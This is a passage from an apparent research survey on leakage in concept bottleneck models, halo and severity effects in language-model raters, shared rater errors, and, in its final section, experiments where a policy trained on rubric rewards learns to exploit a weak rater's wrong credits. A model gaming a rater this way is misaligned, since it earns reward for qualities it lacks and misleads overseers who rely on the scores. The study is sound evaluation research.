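For comparison, they trained one standard concept model on expert labels and another on the answers of LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model, which they asked whether each concept was present in each image. For each task, all five models used the same list of concepts. The tasks were to find a red pill-shaped object in a computer-generated scene (42 concepts), to predict a celebrity's recorded gender from a photograph (39 concepts), and to identify a bird as one of 200 species (112 concepts).

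In the table, "disentanglement" is close to 1 when each score predicts only one concept and close to 0 when each score predicts all concepts equally.

| Task | Concept model | Answer F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | LLaVA answers | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | Language in a Bottle | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
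| | Label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | Vision-language-guided | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Celebrities | Expert labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | LLaVA answers | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| | Language in a Bottle | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | Vision-language-guided | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Birds | Expert labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
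| | LLaVA answers | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| | Language in a Bottle | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | Vision-language-guided | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

On the celebrity photographs, all three families predicted the answer better than the model with expert labels, although their concept scores were much worse. On the shapes, the label-free model predicted the answer nearly as well as the model with expert labels, again with poor concept scores. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that AI labels were as good as expert ones.

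Expert labels did not prevent leakage either. On the shapes, the expert-labelled model scored the concepts almost perfectly and still had a LEAK of 0.18. On the birds, it leaked more than any other model. The near-zero figures for birds are weak evidence that the other models are sound. LEAK counts only the cases in which scores predict the answer better than true values do, and the true values of all 112 concepts are enough to identify every species. Scores can therefore carry a lot of outside information and still predict the species less well than the true values do. Language in a Bottle had almost no measured leakage on this task, but it was also bad at identifying birds.

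Debole and colleagues conclude that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. The table's 15 rows support this for leakage, where the correlation between concept AUC and LEAK is only −0.15, but not for disentanglement, whose correlation with concept AUC is 0.97. Better labels seem to keep concepts separate from one another without keeping out information about the answer. Many of the AUC figures are well below 0.5, the usual value for guessing, so they are safer for ranking the models than as absolute measures.

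Models with the same amount of leakage can also differ in how easy it is to repair. The expert-labelled model and Language in a Bottle have almost the same LEAK on the celebrity photographs. Most of the expert-labelled model's leakage comes from a few concepts, above all "big lips" and "bald", which a developer could drop or relabel, while nearly every concept in Language in a Bottle leaks a little.

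The quality of the AI labels varied by task. Grounding DINO's labels had 97% precision and 90% recall on the birds but 18% precision on the shapes, perhaps because computer-generated scenes differ from its training images. The labeling models were fairly small, and Debole and colleagues did not test larger ones. Current vision-language models would probably give better labels, but the results with expert labels suggest that some leakage would remain.

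### Scrambled labels and a model's own answers

Other tests break the link between a score and its name, then check whether the model is still accurate. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a truck might receive the labels of a tulip, and then retrains each model. The concepts still occur as often as before and in the same combinations, but the labels no longer describe the images. A model whose answers depend on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance.

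The test used photographs from 100 categories, with 892 concepts. Two models that pass on yes/no values, one of them the paper's own, fell to 1% accuracy, which is chance. A model that represents dependencies between concepts differently reached 5%. The label-free model reached 65.3%, compared with 64.8% when it had the correct labels, so the names of its concepts contributed nothing to its accuracy. This is probably because 892 continuous numbers can encode nearly everything the underlying network extracts from an image, whatever the labels are. Debole and colleagues suspect something similar, because the three families they tested had done better on birds in earlier papers that used much longer concept lists.

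Shuffling shows that a model can do without meaningful concepts, but a model with correct labels might still use their meaning. Correcting a model's concepts helps to settle whether it does. When the researchers corrected 50 randomly chosen concepts, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 67.5% for the paper's own model but fell from 64.8% to 61.2% for the label-free one.

*Measuring What Matters* adds a test that does not need the true concept values. The test converts a model's own scores to "yes" or "no" at a threshold of 0.5, then feeds them back as if a person had corrected them. No concept switches between "yes" and "no", so any drop in accuracy must come from losing the graded part of the score or from how the model handles corrections. The test uses cartoon robots of two types, which differ in body parts such as knees and feet.

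With concepts that a person would list and label correctly, the standard model's accuracy did not change when it received its own answers and rose by 27.7 points when it received the true ones. These figures cover only the robots selected for correction. When a language model wrote the list and CLIP supplied the labels, accuracy fell by 7.8 points with either set of answers.

The benchmark also reports Parisini and colleagues' measure of concepts-task leakage for four designs, from a single run. The standard model scored 0.052, and a probabilistic model, which treats each concept as a distribution instead of a single value, scored 0.108. But the standard model's rule, which the researchers had fitted to true yes/no labels, performed no worse when it received the model's yes/no answers instead of its scores, so it did not use the extra information in the scores. Information can leak into the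 scores without affecting the verdict, so a reviewer who wants to explain verdicts needs to know whether the rule uses that information.

Another design had a leakage score of only 0.002 because, before any correction, it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concept scores. A very low leakage score may therefore mean that the answer does not depend on the concept scores.

The same paper reports a large effect on real photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised the accuracy of a model with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from one run, and some of the drop may be an artefact. The researchers "corrected" each label-free score by setting it to a very high or very low value from its usual range, and a whole list of such extreme values is unlike anything in the rule's training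 data. Even so, a reviewer who corrected this model's concepts would have made its answers much worse.

### What the remedies cost

The most common remedy for leakage is to pass only yes/no values to the rule. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares this with passing soft scores, using the same image network for all models on a given task. Its figures for the method of Havasi and colleagues, which produces yes/no scores in sequence, come from an earlier paper and are less directly comparable.

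| Task | Soft scores | Yes/no scores | Yes/no in sequence | Latent-class model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 58.3% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Bird species | 67.5% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| 10 kinds of objects | 69.6% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 71.5% |
| 100 kinds of objects | 39.3% | 38.0% | not given | 40.0% |

Plain yes/no scores lowered performance by at most 1.3 points here. The latent-class model also passes on yes/no values, but it more than made up for this loss. It sorts images into groups with typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body, so evidence for one concept also helps it judge the others.

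However, these "yes/no" models still use the predicted probabilities. They sample many lists of yes/no answers from these probabilities and average the resulting predictions, so a 60% chance of black wings can lead to a different answer from a 90% chance. A rule that turns every score into a yes or no at a cutoff of 0.5 discards more information and could lose more accuracy.

The loss of accuracy also depends on whether the concepts are sufficient for the task. On the shape task that Almudévar and colleagues designed to have poor concepts, Havasi and colleagues' method was far less accurate than a standard model. When Parisini and colleagues removed many of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Given the true concept values, the best rule for the birds fell from 100% to 84% accuracy, and a rule for classifying skin lesions fell from nearly 100% to 84%.

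A rule that is too simple also tends to increase leakage. Suppose a good reply refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones. No weighted sum of "refuses" and "dangerous request" can express this, because refusing is right in one case and wrong in the other. Parisini and colleagues gave linear rules to models on tasks of this general kind, and leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons. With true concept values, the linear rules reached only 69%, 81% and 86% accuracy on three tasks that a more flexible rule could solve. Developers who choose a weighted sum because people can read it may therefore lose accuracy or, if the scores are soft and training can adapt them, get more leakage. In the refusal example, they could avoid the problem by adding "refuses a harmless request" as a separate concept.

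Training can also put more weight on predicting the concepts correctly. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, this reduced leakage but never to zero, and with too much weight the models often failed to learn the task. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that accuracy on the 10 kinds of objects fell from 75.0% to 69.3% when the weight on concepts rose from 0.1 to 3. That model already used yes/no values, so the drop comes from the heavier weight and does not measure how much leakage it removed.

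A side channel adds information, so it should not reduce accuracy, but Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may depend on it so much that the concepts hardly matter. Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage, while Parisini and colleagues take a stricter view. If even a complex rule cannot predict the answer well from true concept values, and no more labelled concepts are available, they would conclude that the task does not suit a concept model.

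### From images to text

Nearly all these measurements come from images, partly because few text datasets have labels for both concepts and answers. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) work with text but use no concept labels. They attach small modules to several layers of a language model and train the modules to produce a short list of numbers, from which the system predicts emotions, toxicity or news topics. After training, they collect the phrases and example texts associated with each number, and a language model proposes a name for the number and checks it against this evidence.

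Ranjbar and colleagues report that the concept model was about as accurate as an ordinary model on toxicity. It was less accurate on emotions, especially rare ones, although starting from a model already trained on the task closed much of the gap. To test whether the model uses its concepts, they remove the ones that most support a prediction and compare the effect with removing the same number at random. If removing the supporting concepts changes the prediction much more, the prediction depends on them.

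This test cannot detect leakage, because removing a number named "insult" would change the prediction even more if the number also reflected the topic of the comment. Measures that compare scores with true values do not apply either, because a concept that gets its name after training has no true values until people label texts for it. Ranjbar and colleagues treat the names as summaries of evidence and don't claim that every number stands for only one concept.

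A prompted language model is easier to test because developers choose the concepts beforehand and people can label a sample of texts. *Measuring What Matters* classifies a language model that answers fixed questions under a decision rule as a concept bottleneck model. Developers can add a few irrelevant questions and see whether the answers help predict the verdict. They can also compare the accuracy of soft and hard scores, as Mahinpei and colleagues recommend. If they have labels for both concepts and verdicts, they can use the method of Makonnen and colleagues. Tests that shuffle the labels don't apply to a rater that isn't trained on them.

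The amount of leakage in image models is a poor guide to what such tests would find. Nobody trains a prompted rater's scores on the answer, so the results on training weights do not carry over. The label-free models are a closer match, because their scores are trained to match a general-purpose model and only the final rule is fitted to the answers. Their strong leakage is a reason to be careful about fitting weights to soft scores. But they used hundreds of scores, so a rule with ten questions would have less room to leak. Their scores also measured similarity, which is vaguer than the probability of "yes" to a specific question.

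Yes/no answers may prevent less leakage in a prompted rater than they did in the image models. A network that learned to detect black wings from shuffled labels could not encode the right answer in its yes/no values. But a language model that reads a whole reply to decide whether it is "judgmental" can often tell whether the reply is good or bad overall. If that impression changes its answers on borderline concepts (a halo effect), the yes/no answers already contain information about overall quality, and cutting the scores at 0.5 will not remove it.

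## Experiments on language models as raters of separate concepts

Splitting a grade into concept scores helps a reviewer only if the scores measure different things. If the rater's overall impression of a text affects all of them (the halo effect), the rule counts that impression several times.

Scores for different concepts tend to be correlated. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single answer. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores.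 Correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on a single quantity, while safety and conciseness hardly depended on it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four other models compare answers on the same five criteria. The average rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

These correlations prove little by themselves, because good texts are often good in several ways and some concepts overlap in meaning. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audits sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or go along with the user, in Google's Gemini models. One of its raters, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also judged whether each response refused or complied, and this judgment explained about 40% of the variance in its sycophancy scores. Some of this overlap may be genuine, since refusing a user can be a way to avoid sycophancy. Comparing a model with human experts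 helps, but people's scores contain noise, which lowers the correlations among them. Better evidence comes from changing one quality of a text at a time or from controlling statistically for the text's overall quality.

### Damaging one quality at a time

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 damage each of 1,000 good texts in 18 ways. Each change was meant to make the text worse on one criterion, and on any broader criterion that includes it, without affecting the others. Forty human annotators judged which criteria a sample of the changes should affect. When they had detailed definitions, their judgments matched the intended effects 94.4% of the time. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 criteria. The table shows how far its average score fell, with the targeted criterion in bold.

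| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | **3.65** | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Fact that contradicts the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | **3.68** | 2.52 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sentence left out | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | **0.11** |

Introducing contradictions into summaries lowered the model's grammar score by three quarters as much as its non-contradiction score, even though changing "other brands are better than Apple" to "Apple is the best brand" does not make a summary less grammatical. The researchers changed only one quality, so the tendency of good texts to be good in every respect can't explain this. Putting sentences in the wrong order should have lowered the coherence score but barely affected it.

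GPT-3.5 did separate some criteria. When the researchers added details that the source did not support, the score for avoiding unsupported content fell by 2.17 and the score for fluency by only 0.27. GPT-4 detected the intended damage better but also changed unrelated scores more. Telling a model to judge only by the stated criterion brought slight, unstable improvements. The same sensitivity to grammar and contradictions appeared even when the prompt left the criterion blank, so it seems to be default behavior rather than a misreading of the definitions.

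These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may separate the criteria better. Developers can test a current rater the same way by editing a sample of texts so that only one listed concept changes, then checking whether the other scores stay the same.

### Measuring halo

Researchers can also estimate halo from ordinary texts, using a method developed in education for human examiners. They fit a model that predicts each score from the text's overall quality, the concept's difficulty and the rater's severity (how low that rater scores in general). Since the prediction already accounts for good texts scoring well across concepts, any remaining correlation between a rater's residuals (actual minus predicted scores) on different concepts is an estimate of halo.

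Suppose a reply's predicted scores, based on all raters, are 6 out of 10 for clarity and 5 for politeness. One rater gives it 8 and 7, so both residuals are +2. On another reply, the same rater is 1 point below the prediction on both concepts. Its residuals rise and fall together, as they would under a halo effect. If it had given the first reply 8 and 5, the politeness residual would have been 0, so the high clarity rating would not have carried over to politeness.

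The estimate has two weaknesses. The model gives each text a single number for quality, so a text with excellent language and a weak argument can produce matching residuals for grammar and vocabulary even if the rater scored both correctly. A rater that scores a whole text differently from the others will also appear to have halo, even if its scores are correct.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used this method in a pre-registered audit, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the scores. Twelve language models from four providers scored 2,377 student essays. Of these, 1,400 were in English and 977 were Brazilian practice essays for the national school-leaving exam, which has five competencies worth 200 points each. On the Brazilian essays, the models' scores for different competencies had raw correlations of 0.48 to 0.79. Residual halo was lower, averaging 0.264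 and ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

Whether 0.264 is high depends on how people do. The planned comparison used trained examiners who had scored two sets of English essays. Their halo was close to zero on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a pooled value of 0.148. The models exceeded this by slightly more than the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the models and the examiners had scored different essays on different scales, so he later had 11 models score the English essays on the examiners' own scale and calculated halo for everyone together:

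| Essay set | Language models, median | Language models, range | Two trained examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model exceeded the examiner with more halo on either set, so there is no credible evidence that language models have more halo than trained people, but it would be too strong to conclude that they have less. The examiners' halo was between 0 and 0.26 in the first calculation and between 0.36 and 0.59 in the joint one, although their scores were the same in both. This is probably because the joint calculation takes each essay's quality mostly from the 11 models, and so counts an examiner's disagreement with them about a whole essay as halo. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the planned result and treats the question as unresolved.

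Halo may come partly from how familiar a text is to the model. Stureborg and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.3, and those it rated 2 averaged 8.2. Summaries that human experts gave the same ratings averaged 6.4 and 6.8. GPT-4 also gave more predictable summaries higher scores for consistency, fluency and relevance, so a preference for familiar wording could raise all four scores at once.

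### One question at a time

Asking about each concept in a separate call is meant to limit halo. Sunkavalli tested this with the six cheapest models on 125 Brazilian essays. With separate calls, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six models. The experiment was small and not pre-registered, but it tests the design choice directly because the essays and models stayed the same.

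When a model writes several scores in one answer, an earlier score can pull the next one towards it, an effect called anchoring. Anchoring could explain GPT-4's correlation of 0.979, but so could a shared impression behind the scores. Stureborg and colleagues therefore moved coherence to different places in the list. GPT-3.5's coherence scores had a correlation with expert ratings of 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came fourth. This suggests that earlier answers do interfere with later ones, though the loss in correlation is modest.

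The other questions in a prompt can also change a yes/no verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts on criteria judged separately and together, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a checklist for each one. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. If changes were independent, an 88.7% match rate per criterion would mean that all the verdicts on a ten-item checklist matched about 30% of the time (0.887¹⁰). Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because repeated runs gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time.

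The same paper trains models to give the same verdicts jointly as they give separately. On research questions, full matches for Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 59%, but Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench. The training teaches a model to match its own separate verdicts, including any mistakes in them.

Feuer and colleagues found that scoring each criterion in a separate call changed the scores dramatically but left the ranking of the models the same. A team that only wants to know which of two models is better may therefore not need separate calls, but a team that publishes a rule with a threshold does, or at least has to use the same format every time.

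### How far criterion scores explain an overall verdict

Many evaluations ask a rater for criterion scores and an overall verdict in the same answer. People then read the criterion scores as the reasons for the verdict. Feuer and colleagues tested this by fitting formulas that predict each rater's overall verdict from its own five criterion scores. They tried a weighted sum and a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores. The better formula explained the following shares of the variance:

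| Rater | Explained by its own criterion scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% |

If a single impression determined everything the rater wrote, the criterion scores would predict the verdict almost perfectly. For the lower rows, noise or considerations outside the list must account for much of the verdict. But some of the unexplained part may be legitimate, because the prompt included an instruction to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject. A rater that follows this instruction might weight correctness heavily for a mathematics question and style heavily for a poem, and a formula with the same weights for every question would not capture these differences.

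A concept rule avoids the problem because it calculates the verdict from the scores alone. Developers can also ask the model for an overall verdict, leave it out of the rule, and read the texts where the two verdicts differ most. Those texts may point to a missing concept.

### Severity and fixed thresholds

A rater can rank texts well and still score them all too low. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below, a spread of 219 points out of 1,000. All 12 models still had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation ignores a constant difference. On the English essays, trained examiners differed from each other by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33%. This exaggerates the contrast because it compares the extremes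 of 11 models with the gap between two people. Measured by standard deviation, the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times the examiners'.

Other tasks show similar differences. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), 10 reasoning models classified 600 answers as accurate or inaccurate. Switching the model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 points, but the models' accuracy rarely changed. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for safety, inserted failures into records of AI coding sessions and had models rate how serious the failures were. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to judge more severely than Claude Sonnet and Opus, so the same alert threshold would send different numbers of sessions to human reviewers depending on the model.

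Severity matters most when a rule has a cutoff. Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 to scores from Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap models. Essays that passed by the human scores but failed by the model's made up 56% of the sample. He then measured the model's average error on 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it from the model's scores on the rest. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so 26% were still on the wrong side of the mark. The correction removes a constant difference but not the model's disagreements with people on individual essays. Severity may also vary with quality. On two of the four English essay sets, all 11 models were harsher on better essays, and on another set the pattern reversed.

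Replacing a model with a newer version can move every score. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions on the Brazilian essays, and all five shifts were larger than chance would produce:

| Old version → new version | Average change, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
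| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | −19 |

Suppose a published rule passes any essay that scores at least 600. After the change from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, an essay would on average have to be good enough to score 733 with Sonnet 4.5 in order to pass. The standard would be much stricter even though the list, the weights and the threshold had not changed. To keep the old standard on average, the developers would have to lower the threshold to 467.

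In a concept rule, a shift in the ratings of one heavily weighted concept can change whether a text passes. With the weights from the refusal example, a new version of the rater that rates "judgmental" 0.2 higher on every text lowers every total by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A refusal that used to score 1.5 now scores 0.9 and fails a threshold of 1. Outsiders therefore learn little from a published threshold unless the developers also publish the rater's version and the prompt.

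Even the format of the prompt affects the scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the responses and the wording of the criteria fixed. When they listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, GPT-4o changed 20% to 24% of its scores, usually by one point. When they replaced the numerals 1 to 5 with Roman numerals, it changed 16% to 23%.

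Developers can detect a shift by keeping a fixed set of texts and scoring it again after each update. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. After detecting a shift, developers can adjust the threshold or recalibrate the scores against human ratings. They may not be able to postpone an update, because providers withdraw old versions. One provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 partway through the audit.

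### Errors that raters share

A developer who doubts one rater might ask a second and trust the scores on which they agree. This works only if the raters make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by Rao and Callison-Burch, tests how much raters' mistakes differ on 5,003 judgments, each pairing a text with one criterion. The judgments come from seven public benchmarks with human labels and are grouped into nine panels. Two panels use yes/no criteria, and the other seven use mostly ordinal criteria (ordered levels such as 1 to 5).

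The raters include three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for the permitted answers without writing text. The table shows agreement among Jev and the three language models on the ordinal panels, measured by weighted kappa. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones.

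| Panel | Raters with one another | Raters with human labels | One person with the other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue replies on set topics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
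| Dialogue replies with a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The automated raters agree with one another more than with the human labels on all seven panels. This does not by itself show that they share mistakes, because people also disagree, and two accurate raters will agree with each other more than with noisy labels. On four of the six panels where the comparison is possible, the automated raters matched the labels better than one person matched the other people.

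The errors are stronger evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors on each ordinal panel about which Jev was most confident, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' answers. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. To estimate the rate that independent errors would produce, they measured how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and label. That rate was 50.3%. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

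Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Of Jev's 84 errors, 72 came from panels with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those. The sample also includes only the classifier's most confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, repeats still exceeded the expected rate, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six panels and by 9 points on the essays.

A second rater is therefore a weak check on a first. If a policy learns during training to exploit an error in one rater, the same exploit may well work on the others. Taking the median verdict of several raters never clearly beat using the most accurate single rater. Letting a classifier answer the cases it was confident about and sending the rest to a language model didn't help much either. With the inexpensive language models, this gained at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

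Combining raters can still reduce noise. In *The Granularity Gap*, differences between responses accounted for 67% of the variance in individual scores. The rest was split about evenly between differences among raters and variation when the same rater scored a response again. Asking one model three times reduces only the variation between repeats. Apollo Research likewise found that combining different models worked better than repeating one. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the raters make.

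Agreement with human labels can also mislead, because a rater could match many labels without measuring the quality they are supposed to record. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that simple models that use only the surface form of texts reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. They propose a stricter standard, under which a verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves the quality in question and change when a small edit alters it.

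### Accuracy and independence

Rao and Callison-Burch also ran the language models on whole rubrics, with all the criteria in one call, and reached the same main conclusions. The raters still agreed with one another more than with the labels on all seven ordinal panels, and 96.8% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's most confident errors. These results need not conflict with Sunkavalli's finding that separate calls halved halo, because they concern accuracy and agreement on each criterion, whereas halo is about how one rater's scores for different criteria move together.

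Suppose a rater is wrong about "apology" and "judgmental" on 20% of texts each. It gets both wrong on 4% of texts if the errors are unrelated, but on 20% if one bad impression causes both. Its accuracy on each concept is 80% either way, so rating each concept in a separate call could make the errors unrelated without changing measured accuracy.

The difference affects the total. If five equally weighted scores each have an error with variance v, and the errors have an average correlation of r, the variance of the total error is 5v(1 + 4r). If we treat residual halo as r, a value of 0.31 makes the total's typical error √2.24 = 1.50 times as large as independent errors would, and a value of 0.16 makes it √1.64 = 1.28 times as large. The effect remains when some weights are negative. A good impression raises "apology" and lowers "judgmental", and both changes raise the total because "judgmental"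 has a negative weight.

Separate calls are most useful when a reviewer will read the individual scores, because four low scores that come from one impression look like four separate faults. Separate calls don't reduce errors that different raters share on the same concept. To find those errors, developers need texts with careful human labels, or edited texts in which they know exactly what changed.

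## Experiments that train a model to earn high concept scores

Those tests used texts that existed before any rater scored them, whereas in training the policy adapts its texts to the rater. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how far a policy exploits its rater's errors and how far it loses qualities that the rubric leaves out.

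### Two raters and a reference panel

The policy in their main experiments was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It trained on 12,519 medical prompts in some runs and 19,806 science prompts in others. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection that language models generated. The rater marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

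(weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight of all criteria.

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give a weight of 5 to "advises urgent care", 3 to "names two warning signs" and −2 to "recommends a prescription drug". An answer that advises urgent care, names no warning signs and recommends no drug earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. All the weights in the RubricHub data were positive, so criteria about faults were worded to reward avoiding them, as in "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".

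Mahmoud and colleagues trained the policy once with a weak rater and once with a strong one in each domain. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers on the same criteria but never supplied a reward. Before training, the researchers compared both raters with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the base model, the policy's starting point:

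| Rater | Domain | Agrees with panel | Credits what panel rejects | Rejects what panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

### Credits that the panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts after every 25 training steps to see what it had learned. They looked only at criteria that the training rater now credited but had not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the new credits have a total weight of 40 and the panel unanimously rejects credits weighing 10, the rate is 25%. Credits that only one or two members reject do not count as errors, so the estimate is conservative.

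With the weak rater, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong rater, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine with the weak rater and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the policy is not exploiting anything. If the policy had stopped changing and the rater wrongly credited a few random criteria each time, every new credit would be an error and the rate would be close to 100%. But with the weak rater in medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stalled, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Random errors would not keep raising the training reward, so the policy must have been learning what the rater wrongly credits.

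Results were similar on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 scored responses against rubrics from physicians. The policy trained with the weak rater improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong rater reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

The panel is a stronger reference than the weak rater, GPT-4o-mini, but not clearly stronger than the strong rater, GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all of them with about 3,200 pass/fail labels from human experts in each domain. The panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini had 76.3 and 74.5. The panel may therefore sometimes be wrong when it rejects a credit the strong rater gave. The weak rater's errors are better established because it was also less accurate when compared with the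 experts' labels.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why the rater had failed in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented:

- **Partly met compound criteria (36.0%).** A criterion requires the answer to recommend stopping a drug and calling a doctor. The answer only recommends stopping the drug, and the rater marks the criterion as met.
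- **Implied content taken as stated (34.6%).** A criterion requires the answer to state that antibiotics do not work against viruses. The answer recommends rest and fluids for a cold, and the rater treats the point about antibiotics as understood.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** A criterion asks for the normal range of fasting blood sugar. The answer explains why doctors measure blood sugar, and the rater credits it for being on the right topic.

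The rater had instructions to mark a compound criterion as met only if every part of it was met, but about a third of the errors were still cases where the answer lacked one of the required parts.

The weak rater made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds of error were nearly the same for both raters and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these errors reflect general weaknesses of checking rubrics with language models. Their method may exaggerate the similarity, because one model described all the errors and was told to leave out the subject matter.

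### Deciding when to stop

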